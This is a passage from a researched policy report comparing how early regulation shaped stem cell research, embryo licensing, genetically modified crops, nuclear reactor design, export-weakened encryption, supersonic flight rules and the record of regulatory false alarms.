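The recovery depended on whether institutions had other sources of money. Output at the 25 leading universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Output at other American institutions fell by about 46% on average and had not fully recovered when the data ended in 2007. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to run duplicate laboratories to keep this work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State funding came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants,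 in December 2005.

The president announced the policy in August 2001, and a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so the announcement can't explain most of that year's decline. Furman and his colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election. They accept that uncertainty, rather than the rule itself, may also have discouraged some of the research in the following years. The policy was also the first to provide steady federal money for this field, so the decline is measured against what scientists had hoped for, not against generous funding that the government withdrew.

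Two other features of the design could make the American fall look larger than it was. If American limits encouraged scientists abroad, the foreign growth would widen the gap. The researchers also counted only work that built on the 16 papers, so they would miss Americans who had moved to a new line of research. The pattern was similar when they compared stem cell papers with the papers printed just before and after them in the same journal issues. When they compared them with other stem cell research, the fall was clear only in 2002–03, but that field probably gained from the policy because many laboratories could switch from human embryonic cells to animal or adult ones.

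The study is good evidence that funding conditions delayed the field by several years, and stronger evidence that they changed who worked in it. The conditions affected scientists who depended on public money, while wealthy universities could fund the research themselves.

### Which differences lasted

The difference in multiple births disappeared. The difference in stem cell output had mostly disappeared by 2007, but the shift towards richer universities remained. President Obama lifted the limit on newer cell lines in 2009, and further legal disputes followed.

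British and American institutions stayed different. The HFEA still licenses clinics and laboratories more than thirty years after Parliament created it. American policy on embryo research changed direction in 1993, 1995, 2000, 2001 and 2009, usually with a change of party in the White House or Congress. State laws also diverged. Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos and recognised them as legal persons, while states including California and New York approved public money for stem cell research.

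Even the American reporting system proved fragile. Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the government laid off the six-person CDC team that tracked the safety, cost and results of fertility clinics under the 1992 law. Progress Educational Trust's *US government cuts key fertility treatment monitoring team* credits the team with encouraging clinics to standardise their practice. The clinics' own society still publishes national results, and 371 of its members reported in 2023, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born*. But patients who use those results are relying on clinics to report on themselves, which Congress had wanted to avoid.

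Factors other than early licensing could also explain Britain's stability. Chesterman points out that reproductive rights have become among the most divisive issues in American politics. An American licensing authority would have faced the same changes of government as the research rules did, and a president hostile to embryo research could have appointed its members.

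## Why did early scrutiny of genetic engineering lead to different results in America and Europe?

In the 1970s scientists in America and western Europe discussed the same hazards of genetic engineering, often at the same meetings, and their laboratories worked under similar rules. Yet in 2019 American farmers planted genetically modified crops on about 71.5 million hectares, while farmers in the European Union (EU) planted them on about 0.1 million. Early scrutiny of laboratories can't explain this difference, because both sides had it. The difference more likely came from the rules each side later wrote for crops, and from events that had little to do with rules.

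### From a pause to guidelines

The debate began with recombinant DNA, which scientists usually copied inside bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces the concern to a summer school in Sicily in 1971. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, described joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and about eighty people discussed the hazards until midnight. As *Trust in Science* explains, they worried most about creating organisms that carried antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins or genes from cancer-causing viruses. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of the people doing the work were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

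In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Most scientists complied, though some had already objected to the drawbacks of safety precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale said such precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay cancer research, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

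The better-known Asilomar meeting followed in February 1975. Its participants agreed that scientists should consider containment when designing an experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, released guidelines based on their recommendations. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, released them before the agency had finished studying their environmental impact because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines therefore let research resume, with restrictions. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them.

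### How containment worked

*CRISPR as agent* notes that the Asilomar statement described four levels of physical containment. The NIH called its versions P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory needed little more than ordinary good practice. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the corridor, so air flowed in instead of out. A P4 laboratory was a sealed facility with airlocks, like those used for the deadliest viruses.

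The NIH added biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For a strain to qualify for the EK2 level, no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the foreign DNA under conditions meant to imitate nature.

The effects of the two kinds of barrier multiply. Suppose someone spills a billion bacteria, roughly the number in a millilitre of dense culture, and one in a thousand (an invented rate) escapes from the building. A million cells get out. If the strain just meets the EK2 standard, the expected number of escaped cells that could pass on the DNA is 0.01. Scientists could therefore use a stronger barrier of one kind to make up for a weaker one of the other. For random fragments of primate DNA, the guidelines allowed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with a strain that had also passed tests in living animals.

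These levels were based on guesses, since nobody had measured the risks. By April 1977, Berg and other originators of the guidelines had concluded that they had vastly overstated the danger, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. One of them, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, sent the NIH director his evidence for relaxing the rules. To test one of the fears, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

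Collingridge would have approved of this arrangement because mistakes were easy to correct. The NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress, and a lower estimate of risk led directly to a lower containment level. The weakness was that the same agency funded the research and wrote its rules, much as a single commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power.

### Congress and Cambridge

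The guidelines applied only to research the NIH funded, so private companies could ignore them. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure everyone followed them. A committee of federal agencies recommended a national law in March 1977, and Kennedy introduced the new administration's bill in the Senate that spring. The House was considering its own bills, but Congress passed none of the bills from either chamber.

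Some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm helped defeat the bills. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press article from the time, reported that new findings had convinced them the research was safe, and that they were lobbying against the strictest provisions, especially those in Kennedy's bill. The scientists also feared that a federal law would let states and cities set tighter limits or ban the work. In June 1977, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill.

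The guidelines probably helped prevent legislation, because opponents of the bills could point to a system that was already working. But the guidelines had also created some of the demand for a law, because they didn't cover private companies. The new evidence mattered at least as much. If it had shown that the bacteria were dangerous, Congress would have been unlikely to accept voluntary rules. A law would not necessarily have stopped the research, however. Britain required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work from 1978, and its scientists continued it.

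Cambridge, Massachusetts, made its own rules for genetic engineering research in addition to the NIH's. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a hearing on the research that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to do in the city. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what followed. A review board of local people met twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists about their experiments and staged debates between rival safety proposals. The city council had threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines by adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

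Cambridge then became one of the world's centres of biotechnology, and the article argues that public participation was essential for building trust. The city's success shows that strict local rules need not drive an industry away, but it is weaker evidence that the rules attracted one, since Cambridge already had Harvard and MIT. The article also lists six other places where civic groups worked out local rules, including Bloomington, Indiana, and Princeton, New Jersey, but not all of them became major centres of biotechnology.

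### Was the agenda too narrow?

Some have praised the Asilomar scientists for their restraint, while Jasanoff and her colleagues have criticized them for treating escape from the laboratory as the only risk. People were already discussing the wider questions in public at the time. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that "genetic engineering" was a common term in the press by the early 1970s, and that many scientists disliked it because it sounded sinister. In 1973 the magazine Medical World News tried to reassure readers with a headline promising "No Brave New World". Berg himself had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of the new biology.

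The narrow agenda let scientists agree on airlocks and weakened bacteria in a few days. They could not have settled who should own modified organisms or whether to alter human genes in that time, but their agreement also included no way to handle those questions when they arose. The 1976 guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of modified organisms, and the NIH later had to decide when to make exceptions. In 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and the following year a federal judge blocked the test because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

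A broader discussion in the 1970s would not necessarily have made people trust modified crops. In 1976 Britain set up an advisory group on genetic manipulation that included trade unionists and representatives of the public interest as well as scientists, but British shoppers still turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s.

Public acceptance may depend more on the product than on early discussion of the technology. Diabetics in Europe and America use human insulin made with genetically modified microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*), and it has never met resistance on the scale that modified crops met in Europe. The microorganisms stay in the factory, the benefit to patients is obvious, and a medicines regulator reviews the insulin before sale. The first widely planted modified crops let farmers spray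 less or weed more easily, which helped farmers and seed companies but offered shoppers little. If early scrutiny of the laboratories had produced lasting trust in genetic engineering in general, that trust should have helped the crops too.

American acceptance of the crops also may not reflect trust. Until 2022, no federal rule required food companies to disclose modified ingredients, so many people ate them without knowing.

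### Product or process

America and Europe adopted different legal approaches to genetically engineered crops between 1986 and 1990. In June 1986, the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, taking the view that genetic engineering posed no special danger in itself and that existing laws could cover its products. The Environmental Protection Agency would review plants that made their own insecticide, as it did other pesticides. The FDA would handle food safety, and the Department of Agriculture would handle risks to other plants.

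In practice, American regulation still depended partly on how a plant was made, though this was unintended. The Department of Agriculture based its authority on laws against plant pests, so it mainly reviewed plants whose makers had used DNA from a pest, usually a bacterium that carries new genes into plant cells. A similar plant made without that bacterium could avoid review.

The EU deliberately based its regulation on how an organism was made. Its 1990 directive required official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment or sold one, whatever its traits. In 2001 the EU replaced it with a stricter directive that kept the same principle.

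There is a reasonable case for a process rule when a technology is new, because officials don't yet know which products will cause trouble and the rule ensures that someone examines every one. The drawback is that officials learn about products one by one while the legal category covers them all, so even after twenty crops prove safe, the twenty-first is still covered. Under the NIH guidelines, by contrast, evidence about one type of experiment could lower the required containment level for all similar experiments.

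The directive's effect is harder to judge because some European governments were already wary of genetic engineering. Denmark had restricted the release of modified organisms in 1986, and the EU adopted its directive partly to stop national rules from diverging and dividing the common market. Distrust may therefore have helped to produce the strict law, and the law may also have increased distrust.

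### Why Europe stopped approving crops

At first, the EU approved more than a dozen modified products under the directive, including an American soybean in 1996. Approvals stopped in October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU tightened its rules. No new approval came until May 2004. The same directive was in force before and during this moratorium, so it can't have caused the moratorium alone.

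A common explanation for the difference is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. Shipments of genetically modified American soybeans began to reach Europe a few months later. People who had just learned that officials could be wrong about beef had good reason to doubt them about soybeans. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) reports that critics and part of the press called the crops "Frankenfoods", and that some environmentalists warned of allergies and antibiotic resistance.

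But the countries that acted against modified crops were not consistently those with the most BSE. Britain had by far the most cases, and its government was not among the five that declared the block. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, more than four years before it found its first case. Portugal had one of the worst outbreaks outside Britain, yet its farmers grow modified maize today. BSE probably increased distrust across Europe, since fear can spread without the disease, but it does little to explain which governments acted on that distrust.

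Retailers affected shoppers more directly. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, started selling tomato paste made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cheaper than ordinary paste, and sold well. These early sales suggest that neither the 1990 law nor BSE had made British shoppers refuse all modified food. The paste disappeared in 1999 as supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients from their own brands. Once supermarkets were using the absence of modified ingredients as a selling point, farmers had little reason to grow modified crops, even if the law allowed it.

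Farm politics also differed. American growers of maize and soya were often large exporters who wanted cheaper weeding, and American companies sold the seed. In Europe, critics warned that modified seeds would increase corporate control over farmers and that their genes would spread to neighbouring fields. Small farmers' organisations were among the strongest opponents.

Conditions on farms also explain differences within Europe. Spain has serious trouble with the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stalks, and has grown a modified maize that resists it since 1998. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of modified maize in 2007, but their government banned its cultivation the next year and planting ended. Both countries were under the same EU law, so the law can't account for the difference.

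The directive made each product depend on official consent and let governments restrict an approved crop if they claimed new evidence of risk, though the French case shows that it did not create the opposition. To block a product, opponents only had to persuade enough governments to withhold approval. American opponents had no similar single decision to block, because the 1986 framework divided regulation among agencies applying older laws. If Europe had copied that framework, French farmers would probably have kept growing modified maize, but supermarkets would still have kept modified ingredients out of many foods.

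### The trade ruling and what farmers plant

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. The WTO's panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had unduly delayed approvals, and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval for them.

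The ruling changed little in European fields. The EU had already started approving products again, mostly for import, and the only modified crop its farmers grow commercially is the insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain. In 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to ban cultivation, and more than half of them used it. A coalition that opposes the crops accepts that Europe has grown almost none because of opposition from consumers and the market, according to *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, on the website of the campaign group GMWatch. This explanation suits the coalition's argument, but the results after 2004 support it, since ending the moratorium did not bring the crops back.

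More than nine-tenths of American maize, soya and cotton now comes from modified seed, while European farmers plant far less of it. The difference in use is much smaller, because European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya. Europe's rules mostly changed where farmers grow the crops, and kept many modified ingredients out of food sold directly to people.

European caution also influenced American farming. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after growers worried that foreign buyers would refuse it. Without European resistance, American farmers might have had modified wheat as well as modified maize, so today's difference in planting between the two regions understates the worldwide effect of Europe's choice.

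### A category that outlived its technology

Gene editing was hard to fit into the EU's legal category of genetically modified organisms. CRISPR, a tool that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. Some of the resulting plants could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. The 2001 directive exempted older methods that cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others, that newer mutation techniques were not exempt. An edited plant could therefore need full authorisation even if a plant with the same mutation produced by radiation needed none.

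The US Department of Agriculture decided in 2016 that a mushroom edited to resist browning needed no review, because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. But the United States has also had trouble updating its rules. In 2020 the department wrote new rules that exempted many edits breeders could achieve by ordinary means, and a federal court struck down the new rules in 2024.

The European ruling also created a practical problem. When breeding and editing produce identical DNA, no laboratory test can tell which method was used, as the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges. Inspectors would have to rely on what companies told them. A 2021 study by the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that the existing law was not fit for these plants. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and Parliament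 approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports.

The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation limits the number and size of the changes, and allows more of them in plants with more copies of their genome. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, it counts as an ordinary plant under most rules. Category 2 covers all other edited plants, which stay under the law on genetically modified organisms with some adjustments. The table shows the main effects.

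| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conventionally bred to tolerate a herbicide | Ordinary seed rules | Ordinary seed rules |
| Edited, with a few small changes | Full authorisation | Verification, then mostly ordinary rules |
| Edited to tolerate a herbicide | Full authorisation | Category 2 authorisation |
| Contains a gene from an unrelated species | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |

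The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* describes the reform as regulating the final plant instead of the process that created it, but the table shows that this is only partly true. The regulation says that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet it imposes the stricter rules only on edited crops. Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category, and even category 1 seed bags must carry a label. The reform doesn't cover microorganisms or animals. Lawmakers also saw no reason to change the rules for plants with genes from other species, the crops that first provoked the dispute, so these remain in their original category.

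The regulation making this partial change entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then, according to the European Commission. As of late 2026, the Commission still had to write the detailed rules on how companies prove that a plant belongs in category 1. By July 2028, 16 years will have passed since CRISPR appeared, with edited plants under the older law throughout, and a category that dates from 1990 will have gone 38 years without a large exception.

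Some opponents want to restore the old category in full. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to overturn the regulation, and German organic plant breeders have filed a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Organic breeders and sellers of food without modified ingredients built part of their business around the old category, so they have a commercial interest in keeping it. Slovakia's seed breeders disagree with the lawsuit. Their association said in TASR's *Šľachtitelia vyzývajú vládu, aby pripravila kvalitnú implementáciu NGT* that public money would be better spent on preparing to apply the new rules.

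This kind of lock-in can weaken. Greece had been a leader of the moratorium, but Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα* notes with disapproval that members of the European Parliament from its governing party voted for the 2026 regulation. Britain inherited the same European category and could change it alone after leaving the EU. It passed an act in 2023 on what it calls precision breeding, followed by detailed regulations in 2025 (Reddie & Grose, *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape*, 2026). England's new system for plants began in November 2025, about two and a half years before the EU's is due to start. That lead is modest for a country that no longer needed the others' agreement, which suggests that much of the European delay came from caution that Britain shared, not only from the difficulty of getting 27 governments to amend a law.

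## Can early attention fix the wrong choice in place?

Europe's legal category for modified crops outlasted much of the evidence behind it. Early attention can also preserve a mistake in the technology itself, if a government backs one design before anyone knows which is best or writes a rule around existing equipment. Nuclear reactors, internet encryption and supersonic aircraft are possible examples, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

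### One design for nuclear power

Few technologies have had as much government attention from the start as nuclear power. The American government built the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 Congress gave control of reactors and their fuel to a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water both as the moderator and to carry heat away. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel must contain more of the easily split form of uranium than the 0.7% found in nature. Raising that share, usually to 3% to 5%, requires an enrichment plant. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) lose fewer neutrons and can run on natural uranium.

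In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Light water won instead, and the economist Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces this to the US Navy, which chose light water for its submarines and paid to develop it. When the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a full-scale power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, it gave the job to the Navy's reactor team, and the station opened in 1957. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had a long lead, and every new plant added to it, much as in Arthur's model of increasing returns.

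American foreign policy also helped light-water reactors. Atomic Insights' *Government Support* recounts that Britain was selling gas-cooled reactors to Japan and Italy, and buyers could fuel these with natural uranium. Light-water reactors needed enriched fuel, which the United States could make in its wartime plants and could refuse to sell, so exporting these reactors gave it some control over other countries' nuclear programmes. By the end of 1975 light water dominated the world market, and Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU, was the only potential competitor left.

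Historians broadly accept that the Navy gave light water its head start. A study on the website of NREL, a US government energy laboratory, also describes the commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. The dispute is over whether light water was the wrong choice. Cowan's abstract describes it as "considered inferior", but its rivals had a mixed record. Britain and France backed gas-graphite reactors for 15 years, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. France sold the last one, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them. France switched to light water in 1969. Britain moved to a more advanced gas-cooled design, and its station at Dungeness B, begun in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983.

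These failures don't settle which reactor design was best, because the American design had years of naval funding before its rivals competed with it. Nobody knows how well a gas-cooled reactor would have worked after the same investment. The answer also depends on what people want from a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium frees a country from relying on foreign enrichment, which helps if the country wants to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied. Light water may have been the better choice for limiting the spread of weapons.

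Scrutiny didn't pick the design either. The Navy acted as a customer, and the AEC's 1954 plan covered five types of reactor, which is close to what Collingridge would have advised. Regulation later strengthened the design's lead. In 1971 the AEC adopted general safety criteria for water-cooled plants, so a company with a different design had to work out with officials which of them applied. In 2019 Congress gave the AEC's successor until the end of 2027 to write rules that suit any type of reactor.

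### Early attention without agreement

Governments also tried to control nuclear technology internationally almost from the start. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violation. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first, and it abstained when a UN commission endorsed the plan that December. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

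Hatz reviews two readings of the plan's failure. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. On this reading, the plan came too early, while the two sides were still unequal. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. But they point out that the shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider giving up control of a weapon, an idea they would normally have dismissed. Acting early may therefore make governments more willing to consider a bold plan, but also make the plan unacceptable to whichever country is behind.

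The first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency, opened in 1957. Its historian, Röhrlich, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the agency promoted nuclear technology as well as controlling it, and drew attention away from the military uses. She adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The failure of 1946 left no rule in place, so it couldn't lock in a bad one. It led to eleven years without an authority, assuming the Soviet Union would have accepted something weaker sooner.

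### Encryption made weak on purpose

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as military equipment, so companies needed a licence to export it. Weaker 40-bit encryption was much easier to export. Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages.

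A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes, but trying every 128-bit key would take it far longer than the age of the universe. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, therefore produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

The weakness spread beyond the exported copies because two computers must agree on a method before they can exchange secrets. The browser sends a list of the settings it supports, and the website's server picks one. An American server had to support the weak settings to serve foreign customers, so engineers wrote them into the common standard. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations and two larger machines. The 1999 version of the standard still included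 the weak settings.

The US government lifted most of the limits in January 2000, but many servers kept accepting the weak settings. Removing these settings might have cut off users with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server, for example on a public wireless network, altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export setting. The server replied with a weak key of a second type, which the old rules had limited to 512 bits, and many browsers accepted it because of a programming mistake. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours on rented computers, for about $100, and read or change the traffic between browser and server. At the time, more than a third of web servers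 with trusted certificates still accepted such keys. In May 2015 another team published a similar attack, Logjam, which relied on a flaw in the standard itself rather than a mistake in the browser.

Of the three technologies, encryption offers the clearest evidence that a government's early choice caused the later flaw. No engineer would otherwise have designed a setting to be breakable, and the settings even had the word "export" in their names, which is close to conclusive evidence. Sloppy programming contributed to FREAK, but the attack could not have worked without the old settings.

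The harm is harder to judge. Browser makers released fixes within weeks, and no public report at the time tied a theft to either flaw. Any intelligence that the United States gained from the limits is secret. The weak settings survived because, once the rule was gone, no one had the job of checking what it had left behind. The Collingridge dilemma would suggest that they survived because change was expensive, but deleting them took a routine update.

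### A speed limit instead of a noise limit

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves that merge on their way to the ground, where people hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound, known as Mach 1, over the United States without special authorisation.

The FAA's concern was noise, but it limited speed. Its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 nobody had good technology for monitoring and controlling booms, and researchers could not say how strong a boom people would accept. Officials foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they provided special authorisations partly so that someone could prove it. But the authorisations cover only research and testing in isolated areas, so a company could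 demonstrate a quiet supersonic aircraft but could not sell tickets for it.

A speed limit therefore gave manufacturers little reason to make booms quieter. In 2003 American engineers showed that a fighter with a reshaped nose made a weaker boom, but the speed limit stayed the same. The FAA had proposed noise limits for supersonic take-offs and landings in 1990, then withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic rules, and by 2021 the FAA had simplified the application for test flights.

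President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to take steps to repeal the ban within 180 days, and the agency signed its proposal on 30 June 2026, nearly seven months after that deadline. Under the proposal, operators could fly at any speed if the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong. AIN (2026) reports that the first flights would rely on Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground (about 340 metres per second) than in the cold air at cruising height (about 295). An aircraft flying at Mach 1.15 is faster than sound at its own height but not at ground level, so in calm air the boom bends upward before it reaches the ground. Faster aircraft would need a shape that produces a quieter boom. At Mach 1.15, a journey of 4,000 kilometres would take about 3.3 hours, compared with 4.4 hours at an airliner's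 usual Mach 0.85.

In late August 2026 the ban on overland supersonic flight was still in force. Comments on the proposal to end it had closed on 17 August, and Beveridge & Diamond, in *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), expected opposition from environmental and noise groups. The FAA had not yet proposed new limits for take-off and landing, and it had until June 2027 to finalise its noise standards. In August it also excused supersonic test flights from detailed environmental review in most cases (DLA Piper, 2026). Congress was considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

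The ban probably isn't the main reason people stopped flying faster than sound. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France operated it regularly, largely because it burned so much fuel. A quieter aircraft allowed to cross America at supersonic speed might have found more buyers, but nobody knows how many. The FAA has estimated only the new rule's paperwork savings, at about $2.4 million.

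### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In nearly all the cases, officials ignored a warning that proved correct. Critics of precaution argue that early action often guards against harms that don't exist, but when the editors of the first volume asked industry for examples, they received none that they thought suitable.

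Hansen and Tickner try to fill this gap in a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly in books and articles critical of regulation, and found 88. They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk, whether by a ban, a restriction or a label, and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. Only four cases qualified. The table totals the verdicts in their list.

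| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and health |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Not all four decisions restricted a product, and only the last held back a fairly new technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as severely as the year before. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that had infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, but the epidemic never came. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that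 caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it doesn't do so in people. The last case was irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for bacon in 1968 after animal studies found harm, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. By then, a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precaution. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value. Such criteria could label a harmless substance dangerous, which may explain why Hansen and Tickner found so few false alarms.

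The uncertain cases matter even more, because if all 32 were harmless, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from about 5% to 41% of the list. Some verdicts are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner classed the link between BSE and human disease as uncertain, although the British government had accepted it as probable in 1996. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they doubt that this would change the main finding.

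Neither percentage shows how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases come from critics' complaints and nobody has a list of every precautionary rule. Prevented harms also leave no record, so critics can later call a useful rule unnecessary. When a rule keeps a harmless product off the market, people don't use it, so the evidence that would prove it harmless may never exist. The useful drugs that Peltzman thought America had lost after 1962 could not appear on a list like that of the 88 cases.

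Some false alarms also do harm when no regulator acts on them. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner exclude such cases because they are studying regulation. A government body with no power to restrict anything could do similar harm by publishing a false warning.

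Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to tell whether a precaution had any effect. Critics say that needless fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped American reactor construction. Hansen and Tickner answer that the decline had already begun. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Expensive borrowing and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of this. But as Korzekwa argues, safety rules also raised construction costs, so cost and regulation are not entirely separate explanations.

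### Rules that are easier to undo

Since false alarms are hard to count, it makes sense to ask how much harm each one does. Hansen and Tickner think that the saccharin and irradiation alarms did limited damage because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene in food factories. The swine flu alarm did much more. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme, following reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

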